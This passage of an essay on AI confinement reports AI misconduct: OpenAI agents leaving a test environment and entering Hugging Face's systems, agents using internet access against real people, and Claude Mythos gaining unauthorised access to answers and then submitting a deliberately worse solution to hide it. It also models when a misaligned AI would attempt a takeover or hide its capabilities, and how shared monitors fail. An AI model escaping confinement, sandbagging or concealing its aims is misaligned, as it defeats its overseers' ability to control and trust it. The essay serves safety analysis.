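More computing power would not help, because the limit applies to every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a related result, Rice's theorem, extends the limit to any property that some programs have and others lack. Superintelligence is one such property, so people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

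However, the proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A laboratory needs good reasons to trust the barriers around the particular system it is running, not a test that is right about every possible program.

The impossible test also has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A laboratory can tolerate a test that blocks some harmless programs, and the proof does not rule out a useful test of this kind. Operators can also set limits that don't require predicting what a program will do. For example, they can stop any program after an hour, even though there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever.

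One of the paper's own examples, the busy beaver, shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in a particular case. A busy beaver is, roughly, the program of a given tiny size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known candidate with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival machines remained unsettled. In 2024, after years of work on this case, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them and proved that the candidate was the busy beaver for its size.

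A large AI model is far harder to analyse than a five-state machine. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly, has worked only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about what a restricted system could achieve and doesn't follow from the undecidability of the halting problem.

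Their argument also assumes that the program can take at least one harmful action. Confinement is meant to leave it with none. Alfonseca and colleagues mention putting the machine in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but say this could mean giving up the machine's enormous benefits. This is much the same as Lampson's objection to complete isolation.

Laboratories have no universal test and cannot yet verify a large model, so they have to judge their barriers mostly by experience. That experience can mislead them if the barriers have held only weaker systems, if several barriers depend on one part, or if monitoring leaves out internal work. Failure also becomes more likely with more runs and as operators find reasons to loosen the limits. Most of these conditions were present in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

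### Barriers tested only against weaker systems

The best evidence on how quickly a barrier can become obsolete comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that testers ask a model to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports results from the hardest range the institute has built. Zero Energy imitates a well-defended company network, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

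OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, without human help. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Twelve runs are not many, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. The change since April is also large. That month, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier and much weaker network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

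Several features of the test made success easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

The missing safeguards are less reassuring for a laboratory, because developers keep versions of their models that comply with any request and sometimes reduce safeguards for internal tests. The lack of defenders matters more, because a good security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, though only a little over five hours to notice the fastest one. The effect of the extra access is hard to judge. The test also measured breaking into a network, while confinement has to stop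 a system from getting out. But many of the same skills apply, and an agent that works for a laboratory already has legitimate access to part of its network.

The difference between the models is the most useful result for judging confinement. A company that had tested Zero Energy only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a perfect record and no warning about the next model.

Even when the model stays the same, testers need many attempts without a failure to show that a barrier is reliable. A barrier that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 and a 5% chance of surviving the first 300. Testers therefore need about 300 attempts without a failure before they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. The laboratory has to restart the count whenever it trains a better model.

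### Many runs and shared parts

Suppose a laboratory puts three barriers around every run of an AI agent: an isolated computer, a filter on its connections and an automated monitor. If each barrier fails in one run in 100, independently of the others, all three fail together in one run in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Even if each run has only a one-in-a-million chance of complete failure, a laboratory that carries out a million independent runs has about a 63% chance of at least one. The chance of none is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%.

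A large developer could complete a million runs within days. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level in AI research, one developer's computing power could run AI equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. If only 200,000 of them each completed one run a day, they would complete a million in five days.

Another barrier of the same quality would reduce the chance of a complete failure in a million runs from 63% to 1%, which is a strong argument for using several barriers. But directly confirming a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million test runs without a failure. A laboratory would have to test each barrier separately and multiply the failure rates, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

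The three barriers are not independent if they all rely on the same part, such as one administrator account or one piece of software. Suppose this part fails once in 1,000 runs and each failure disables all three barriers. The risk that all three fail in a run is then about 0.001001, almost all of it from the shared part.

| Barriers | Complete failures per run | At least one in 1,000 runs | At least one in 100,000 runs | At least one in 1,000,000 runs |
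|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Four independent | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Three with a shared part | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Four with a shared part | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With the shared part, the laboratory's risk reaches 63% after 1,000 runs instead of a million. Adding a fourth barrier would barely reduce that risk, but making the shared part ten times more reliable would cut it to about 10%.

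Lampson's trusted operating system is a shared part of this kind, because every limit on the confined program depends on it. In July, OpenAI's agents had separate tasks but used common infrastructure. The company has since built controls meant to prevent a single compromised part from giving access, by itself, to the internet or to other internal networks.

The shared part can also be an AI model. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one leading AI agent to monitor another as typical. If both agents came from the same training process, they may have the same blind spots, and the monitor may approve the mistakes that the other is likely to make. Anthropic is exposed to this risk because Claude writes most of the company's code and reviews every proposed change. A second Claude reviewer would catch some random mistakes but would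 be much less useful against an error that every copy tends to make.

The example also treats runs as independent, although they use copies of one model. In the network test, a given model either always succeeded or always failed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model can defeat the barriers in every run and a 99% chance that it never can. The average risk per run is then 1%. A million independent runs at that risk would almost certainly include a confinement failure, but here the chance of any failure is only 1%. If the model can defeat the barriers, though, confinement fails in every run. The risk then comes mostly from introducing a new model, and a long record without failures under the old one offers little protection.

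Real systems probably fall between these two extremes, since Mythos Preview's results varied between attempts. Copies of a system can also share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so one failure of confinement may lead to more.

The risk also depends on how often agents try to get around their limits. The evaluation in question had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort. Research includes many unsolved problems and some that have no solution, so a laboratory that gives agents such work may see the same behaviour unless it also teaches them to stop.

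### Monitoring that leaves out internal work

Before July, OpenAI had invested heavily in monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. These monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

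The evaluations, which were among OpenAI's most dangerous tests, also lacked the protections that surround its public products. In a later test, the company found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. In the worked example, a hundredfold reduction has the same effect as adding another barrier.

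A company can easily leave internal tests unmonitored, because it may assume that isolated tests need less protection than public products. But internal work often involves newer and more capable models, so leaving it unmonitored is especially risky. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

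People can also see warning signs without recognising what they mean. One OpenAI team noticed signs of unexpected agent behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. The volume of activity makes this worse. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At one event a minute, a person would need about seven working weeks to read them.

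Laboratories therefore need AI to do much of the monitoring. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and warn that people who do less research may lose the expertise to recognise faults themselves. Monitoring more of an AI system's activity will also help less if misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

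Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories tightened their barriers quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities. A barrier can work without a monitor, but if it fails, operators may not find out, and they will keep counting failed runs as successes when they estimate how safe the barrier is.

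### Reasons to loosen the limits

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to learn what the models could do. If a model refuses to attempt a dangerous task, testers learn little about whether it could complete it. Organisations with no product to sell face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber test so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used this access to act against real people and systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

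To measure a dangerous ability accurately, testers have to give the model some room to use it. They can reduce the danger by building better imitations of the outside world, but a poor imitation may lead them to underestimate the model. The safest test may therefore not be the most informative one, and someone has to decide how much extra risk to accept for the information.

Companies doing AI research also have commercial reasons to loosen confinement. An agent can't work through the night if it needs a person's approval every ten minutes, and it can't improve the company's code without access to it. OpenAI says strengthening its research environments after July took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its most advanced research.

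A security review would hold up more research during a takeoff. If AI has made research ten times faster, a one-week review delays as much progress as a ten-week review would have before. A company that fears losing its lead would feel the most pressure to shorten the review when its systems were improving fastest and its earlier tests were going out of date most quickly.

Incidents also push developers to strengthen confinement. OpenAI has improved isolation and monitoring and restricted access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which also makes the weights harder for outsiders to steal. Repairing barriers after a failure can steadily improve them, as long as the early failures do limited harm. The harm in July was limited. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

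## Harm through the outputs a confined system is allowed to give

OpenAI did not want its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, but most of what an AI produces inside a laboratory leaves with the operators' approval. Confinement doesn't limit what people then do with it. Engineers merge the AI's code, chemists make the molecules it proposes, and managers act on its forecasts.

An approved output can cause harm that nobody, including the AI, intended, or harm that the AI intended and the operators failed to spot. Unintended harm is more plausible because it doesn't require the AI to have hidden aims.

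### Oracle AI and Lem's two medicines

An oracle AI (one that can only answer questions) affects the world through its answers even if its barriers are perfect, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Even an oracle that isn't generally intelligent can be risky. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), one that covers a single field could give answers that its users find hard to verify.

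Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate the danger with a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In their version, people ask an oracle AI to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the genes are dangerous only in combination. The AI found this plan by searching many options for the best way to reach the goal people gave it, without any wish to exterminate them.

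The original, in Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964), is more instructive. Lem's machine regulates a country's economy, so it has much more power than an oracle. It predicts that population growth will lower the standard of living, and plans to add a fertility-reducing chemical to the drinking water. The machine has to publish its plans, so a board of human advisers sees this one and blocks it.

The machine then looks for less direct ways to reach the same target. It notices that population growth is slower where people use a certain medicine for tooth decay, and it reports this to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility. But the medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a medicine for hair loss. The scientists miss this because they don't also give the animals the hair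 loss medicine.

Nobody in this story is careless. The machine has found only a correlation and has no information about genes, so it isn't concealing anything. The board has advance notice and runs a sensible experiment on the right question, but still reaches the wrong answer.

In Lem's account, when the board blocks several plans in a row, the machine pursues the same target by more roundabout methods, so the plans that get through are increasingly those whose effects the board can't trace. A laboratory that keeps asking its AI for new proposals until one passes review runs a similar risk, because that proposal may have passed only because reviewers didn't recognise its dangers. Blocking far more proposals wouldn't solve the problem, since Lem expects that to make the machine's regulation useless.

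This scenario is a weak account of human extinction. Falling births would show up in official statistics long before the population became dangerously small, and people without both mutations would go on having children. The scenario explains much better how a harmful output could pass a competent review.

### Why checking outputs one at a time misses combinations

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the problem in terms of message length. Suppose operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. Five bits allow 32 different messages. To choose among 1,024 possible answers, the operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They consider each half safe, but together the halves form a 10-bit message, and the operators never established that all 1,024 of those are safe.

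Two oracles could exploit this by colluding. A single oracle that cared about the long-term result of many answers could also exploit it by spreading a dangerous message across them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, and want operators to settle that reward before asking another question. This removes a motive for planning across answers, but it wouldn't have helped in Lem's story, where nobody planned the combination.

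The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of outputs. A laboratory that takes 1,000 outputs a day from its AI collects 365,000 in a year, which form about 67 billion pairs. If one pair in a trillion were dangerous, there would be about 0.07 dangerous pairs a year on average. Ten times as many outputs would form a hundred times as many pairs, about seven of them dangerous. Reviewers who checked each output separately could not recognise any of these dangerous pairs, however careful they were.

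Reviewers can ignore most pairs because they are unlikely to interact, as with a change to a payroll program and a new alloy. Pharmacists handle a similar problem by comparing a new prescription with the medicines a patient already takes. But such checks catch only interactions that somebody already suspects. Lem's hair-loss medicine had also been on sale for some time before the machine promoted the other one, so even a review of every pair of the machine's own proposals would have missed the danger of combining them.

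### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models, and ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the tests produced knowledge of them. That knowledge became a hazard without any model needing to escape or deceive anyone.

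The companies say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat" three days earlier, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' later statement doesn't contradict them, because a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

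The harm could still come later. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting data they hope to decrypt once AI breakthroughs mature. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to new encryption standards by the first half of 2027. That will protect future messages, but not those that somebody has already copied.

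Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production.

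In December the companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The danger now depends partly on whether the findings stay secret and partly on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. Secrecy may not delay this for long, since two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

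They also argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument in cryptography, where a replacement already exists, but it would be much weaker for a discovery with no known defence, such as a way to make a disease more lethal. Broken encryption could expose bank records and state secrets, but it is hard to see how it would end civilisation by itself. The December case is evidence only that tests of an unreleased model can produce hazardous knowledge.

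### How many harmful outputs get through

An example with illustrative numbers shows how faster research affects review. Suppose a laboratory takes 1,000 outputs a day from its AI, one in 100,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 99% of the harmful ones. Later, when AI does more of the research, the laboratory takes ten times as many outputs and reviewers catch only 90% of the harmful ones.

| | Before | After |
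|---|---|---|
| Outputs a day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outputs a year | 3.65 | 36.5 |
| Share of harmful outputs caught | 99% | 90% |
| Harmful outputs accepted a year | About 0.04 | About 3.7 |
| Chance of accepting at least one in a year | About 4% | About 97% |

The laboratory goes from accepting one harmful output every 27 years to accepting one about every 100 days, although its AI is no more dangerous per output. The extra volume raises the rate tenfold. The drop from 99% to 90% in the share of harmful outputs that reviewers catch raises it another tenfold, because the share they miss rises from 1% to 10%.

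False alarms could cause such a drop. If reviewers also wrongly stop 1% of the harmless outputs, they raise about 3,650 false alarms in the first year and fewer than four true ones. An engineer who has seen hundreds of false alarms in a row will probably start to approve flagged outputs without checking them properly. The laboratory could hire more reviewers or use AI reviewers, but the AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the system they check.

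Some outputs also take far more work to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up and harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

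These checks test only whether a result is correct, and a correct result can still be harmful. An attack on encryption, for example, is dangerous because it works. A laboratory could therefore automate nearly all of its correctness tests and still need people to judge what effects a result might have.

The example covers harm of every size, from a faulty product to a disaster. If one harmful output in 10,000 could cause a global catastrophe, the busier laboratory would accept such an output about once every 2,700 years. If the share were one in 100, it would accept one about every 27 years. The example shows how quickly review can deteriorate, but it is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows the real share.

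### False warnings and staged crises

In Turchin and Denkenberger's cases of deliberate harm, the AI invents or creates a danger so that its operators will release it.

A confined AI can give a false warning using only words, but the warning works only if the operators believe in the danger and can't check it in time. They also have to believe that the AI can help only if they release it, which is probably the hardest part to make convincing. An AI that knows how to stop an epidemic can usually write down a plan for people to examine and carry out while the AI stays confined. A few dangers, such as an attack by a rival AI, might move too fast for this, so a deceptive system would do best to invent one of those.

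Operators also have reason to distrust any warning that comes with a demand for release. Suppose that in a given year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a real danger that only a released AI could avert, and a one-in-20 chance that the AI would falsely claim there was one. About 98% of such warnings would then be false. These figures are also made up, but a real emergency of this kind would surely be rare. A laboratory could reasonably decide in advance never to treat a confined system's warning as grounds for releasing it.

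Creating a real crisis through a text channel would be far harder. An AI that could steer governments into a nuclear war with approved advice could probably talk its operators into releasing it without starting a war. War would also threaten the data centres and power stations the AI needs. Starting one makes some sense only for an AI that expects its operators to switch it off soon and has no better option.

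Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the motive for manipulation altogether. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows.

1. The operators ask a question that an automatic system can later check, such as what profit a company will make.
2. On a small, random share of occasions, nobody sees the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and the operators switch it off before they read the answer.

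The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. They assumed that a published prediction would influence investors and customers. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its answers, but its predictions stayed wrong when people did read them.

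The design also limits operators to questions whose answers a machine can score. This excludes much of what a laboratory wants from a research AI, such as promising ideas. The design also wouldn't have prevented the harm in Lem's story, because an honest and accurate answer can still have consequences that nobody foresees.

### Whether a confined AI would seek power

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else, as most people pursue money. Some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning they would help with almost any final aim. The usual examples are survival and resources, which are both forms of power. Turchin and Denkenberger expect very different AIs to act alike under time pressure because of these convergent goals.

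Part of the pressure to act quickly would come from rivals. One guess from 2018 was that about 100 teams were working towards human-level AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years, or about one a week. An AI that waited a month might then have several competitors. The figure of 100 looks too high now that a handful of companies lead the field, but fewer rivals could still create time pressure.

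Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many aims but denies that we can infer much from this about what AI will do. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI having so few scruples of this kind that it would permanently disempower humanity to get what it wants. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments, including the mathematical ones, don't establish that AI would be like this.

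Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than his logic. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can answer such a question well and still behave differently during a task. OpenAI's agents treated breaking into Hugging Face as a means to an end, though their goal was narrow and far from the kind of ambition that Thorstad doubts.

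In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. However, the claim may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is a problem for Turchin and Denkenberger, because a young AI that is still confined usually has a poor chance of gaining such power.

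### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an AI wants power and a failed attempt to gain it would end its prospects. It might act early and probably fail, or behave well for years before trying. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes this as a trade-off. The AI's chances may improve as it becomes more capable, but further training may change its aims, which the post calls "goal decay", or its developers may abandon it for a different model.

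A simple inequality captures the choice. Acting now pays only if

p(now) > s × p(later)

- p(now) is the chance that an attempt today would succeed.
- p(later) is the chance that a later attempt would succeed.
- s is the chance that the AI's aims survive until then, in the AI itself or in a successor.

If p(now) is 0.05 and p(later) is 0.6, acting now is better only if s is below about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.6). Suppose the aims have a 60% chance of surviving each new generation. If the wait lasts four generations, s is about 13%, so waiting is still better. If it lasts five, which is 15 months at three months per generation, s is just under 8% and acting now is slightly better.

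This compares only two dates, but an AI could also act between them. The post suggests there would be a best time to stop waiting. The table shows the overall chance of success, s × p, if the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 5% to 60% over five generations. These figures are also illustrative.

| Generations waited | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall, if 30% survive each generation | Overall, if 60% survive | Overall, if 90% survive |
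|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | **5.0%** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 12% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.3% | **9.0%** | 20.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.1% | 4.7% | **35.4%** |

With 60% survival, the AI does best to wait two generations and then make an attempt that fails three times out of four. With 30% survival, it does best to act at once, even though 19 attempts out of 20 would fail. An early attempt is therefore likely to give people a warning, provided that the failure does limited damage, which is a lot to assume if the attempt involves a staged war.

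If successors share the AI's aims, s is close to 1 and waiting is much the better choice. When s is 95%, waiting gives the AI a 57% chance, compared with 5% if it doesn't wait. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that successors would share its aims. An AI may care only about itself, and two models that both have the wrong aims may well have different ones. Developers can make such differences more likely by changing the training data between generations. Salib (2024) adds in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI, like its makers, risks building a competitor if it has no reliable way to align a more capable system.

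A laboratory that keeps changing its training data gives a misaligned AI less reason to wait. The laboratory might therefore face more attempts to cause harm, but from weaker systems that are easier to defeat.

The inequality also leaves out the option of never making an attempt, which Saklakov (2026) includes in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI earns a reward for every period it stays in operation. People have a fixed chance of shutting it down in each period, and it can end that risk by taking control, at some loss of reward. In his example, a far-sighted AI values each period's reward at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods' reward and taking control is worth 99 minus the loss, so the AI does better by taking control unless the loss is very large.

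However, Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If failure means shutdown and taking control involves no losses, the AI needs more than about a 51% chance of success for the attempt to be worth more than cooperation (50.25 ÷ 99). An AI with a 5% chance would do about ten times better by cooperating, as long as it gets something it values from staying in service. The case for a desperate early attempt therefore depends on the AI valuing only control.

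Redwood Research suggests paying such systems to make cooperation more attractive. Developers would put money in a foundation that serves the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work. Redwood Research thinks the main difficulty would be getting the AI to believe the promise. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* says that an AI with unusual aims could trade, argue for legal rights or try to persuade people, and would probably try these before making a risky bid for power.

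All of this assumes that the AI makes such calculations well. Another commenter expects some systems to act too early and others to wait too long. Waiting also requires certain beliefs and motives. According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and believe that performing well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs.

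An AI that did wait would have reason to hide its aims, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, and perhaps its abilities too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. In this model, if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide their capability whenever they would lose less by hiding it than (1 − η)V, where η is the chance that an evaluation detects the concealment and V is what the AI gains by continuing to run. If V is 100 and evaluations detect half of all concealment, an AI hides its capability whenever it would lose less than 50 by doing so. Well-meaning AIs do this too, since they also lose if people halt them. Operators might therefore underestimate p(now) when it mattered most.

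A confined AI could do harm while it waits. Redwood Research describes an AI that writes insecure software or does deliberately poor safety research, which leaves the laboratory more vulnerable to later systems. The AI would deliver this work through approved channels, and the flaws would look like ordinary mistakes. This kind of deliberate harm seems more plausible than a staged war, because it doesn't need a dramatic success and the AI risks little if a reviewer catches one piece of bad code.

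### From an output to a global catastrophe

The deliberate cases contain the most speculative steps. Nobody has shown that a confined AI would want power badly enough to start a war for it, or that it could cause one through advice. The early steps toward unintended harm are better supported, because the December discoveries came out of ordinary testing and reviewers in every field miss errors. It is speculative that one of these outputs, or some combination of them, would do enough harm to end civilisation before people noticed and stopped using them.

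How likely people are to stop in time depends on what kind of output it is.

| Output | What has to happen before it does harm | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Design for a medicine or material | Factories make it and people use it | Trials, regulators, monitoring after it goes on sale |
| Hazardous discovery | Somebody obtains it and turns it into an attack | Secrecy, early repairs by defenders |
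| Strategic advice | Leaders act on it | Other advisers, independent intelligence |
| Warning of a danger | Operators release the AI | Independent checks, a rule against release |
| Code | Somebody approves it and computers run it | Review, tests, gradual introduction |

Physical production is the best safeguard on this list. A harmful medicine has to go through factories and pharmacies, which takes months or years, and it will usually injure some patients before it reaches everyone, so doctors have a chance to notice and withdraw it. This safeguard would fail against Lem's medicine because its effects appear only after the mutations have spread. It would also be weaker against a contagious biological weapon, because people have to make only the first batch.

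Code doesn't have to be manufactured, so a company can install an update on millions of machines within hours. A fault that appears only under rare conditions may be on all of them before anyone notices it. People can also withdraw bad code quickly if the systems they need for the repair still work. Laboratories accept code from their AI more readily than any other output, and some of it goes into the tools that train and test the next model.

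## Flaws passed on to successors that are released

A laboratory that accepts code from its AI is usually also letting that AI help build its own replacement. The AI may choose training data, write the code that runs the training, grade the successor's attempts and test the finished model. A flaw in the older system can affect any of this work, and the company may then release the result itself:

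1. A laboratory uses a flawed AI to help build a successor.
2. The flaw, or another that it causes, enters the successor through the data, the code or the grades.
3. The laboratory tests the successor, partly with the flawed AI's help, and finds nothing wrong.
4. The company releases the successor, and customers connect it to their email, software and businesses.
5. The successor does harm in a situation that the tests didn't cover.

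Nothing has escaped, because the operators chose to release the successor.

Customers would notice a common fault within days, so a flaw passed on to a released successor probably appears rarely. If it appears in one conversation in ten million, a laboratory that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a product that handles a billion conversations a day, it would appear about a hundred times a day. Most such flaws would be harmless or annoying. A global catastrophe would require a much worse flaw, such as a readiness to act against people when the stakes are high and nobody is checking.

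A misaligned AI could put a flaw into its successor on purpose, training data could carry one over by accident, or training could create one by rewarding the wrong behaviour. The evidence for these causes varies widely.

### Deliberate corruption

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could give a single misaligned AI a chance to corrupt every later AI. It might need to succeed only once, because the corrupted successor could do the same to the next model. Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors if oversight is too weak. Neither paper describes an actual case.

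To deliberately pass its aims on to a successor, an AI would have to have aims of its own, care what happens after it is replaced, and know how to give the successor those aims. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI the aims they want. An AI that managed to pass on its aims would have less reason to risk an early attempt at taking power.

Sabotage is easier than passing on specific aims. An AI could weaken a safety test, leave out training examples that would teach its successor to avoid some bad behaviour, or report results selectively. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was hiding its own cheating,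 but the same behaviour from an AI that reports on a successor's tests would mislead the people who decide whether to release that successor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model on answers from an older one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can transfer traits with no visible connection to the answers, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

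1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student became more likely to name cats, although it had trained only on numbers. A person who read the training data would have found nothing wrong, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits would miss the signal too. They made the effect 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This suggests that the signal depends more on details of the weights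 than on what the data means.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A laboratory that makes each new model by training the previous one further would meet this condition.

However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, 20% when the instructions were different,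 and 13% when there were none.

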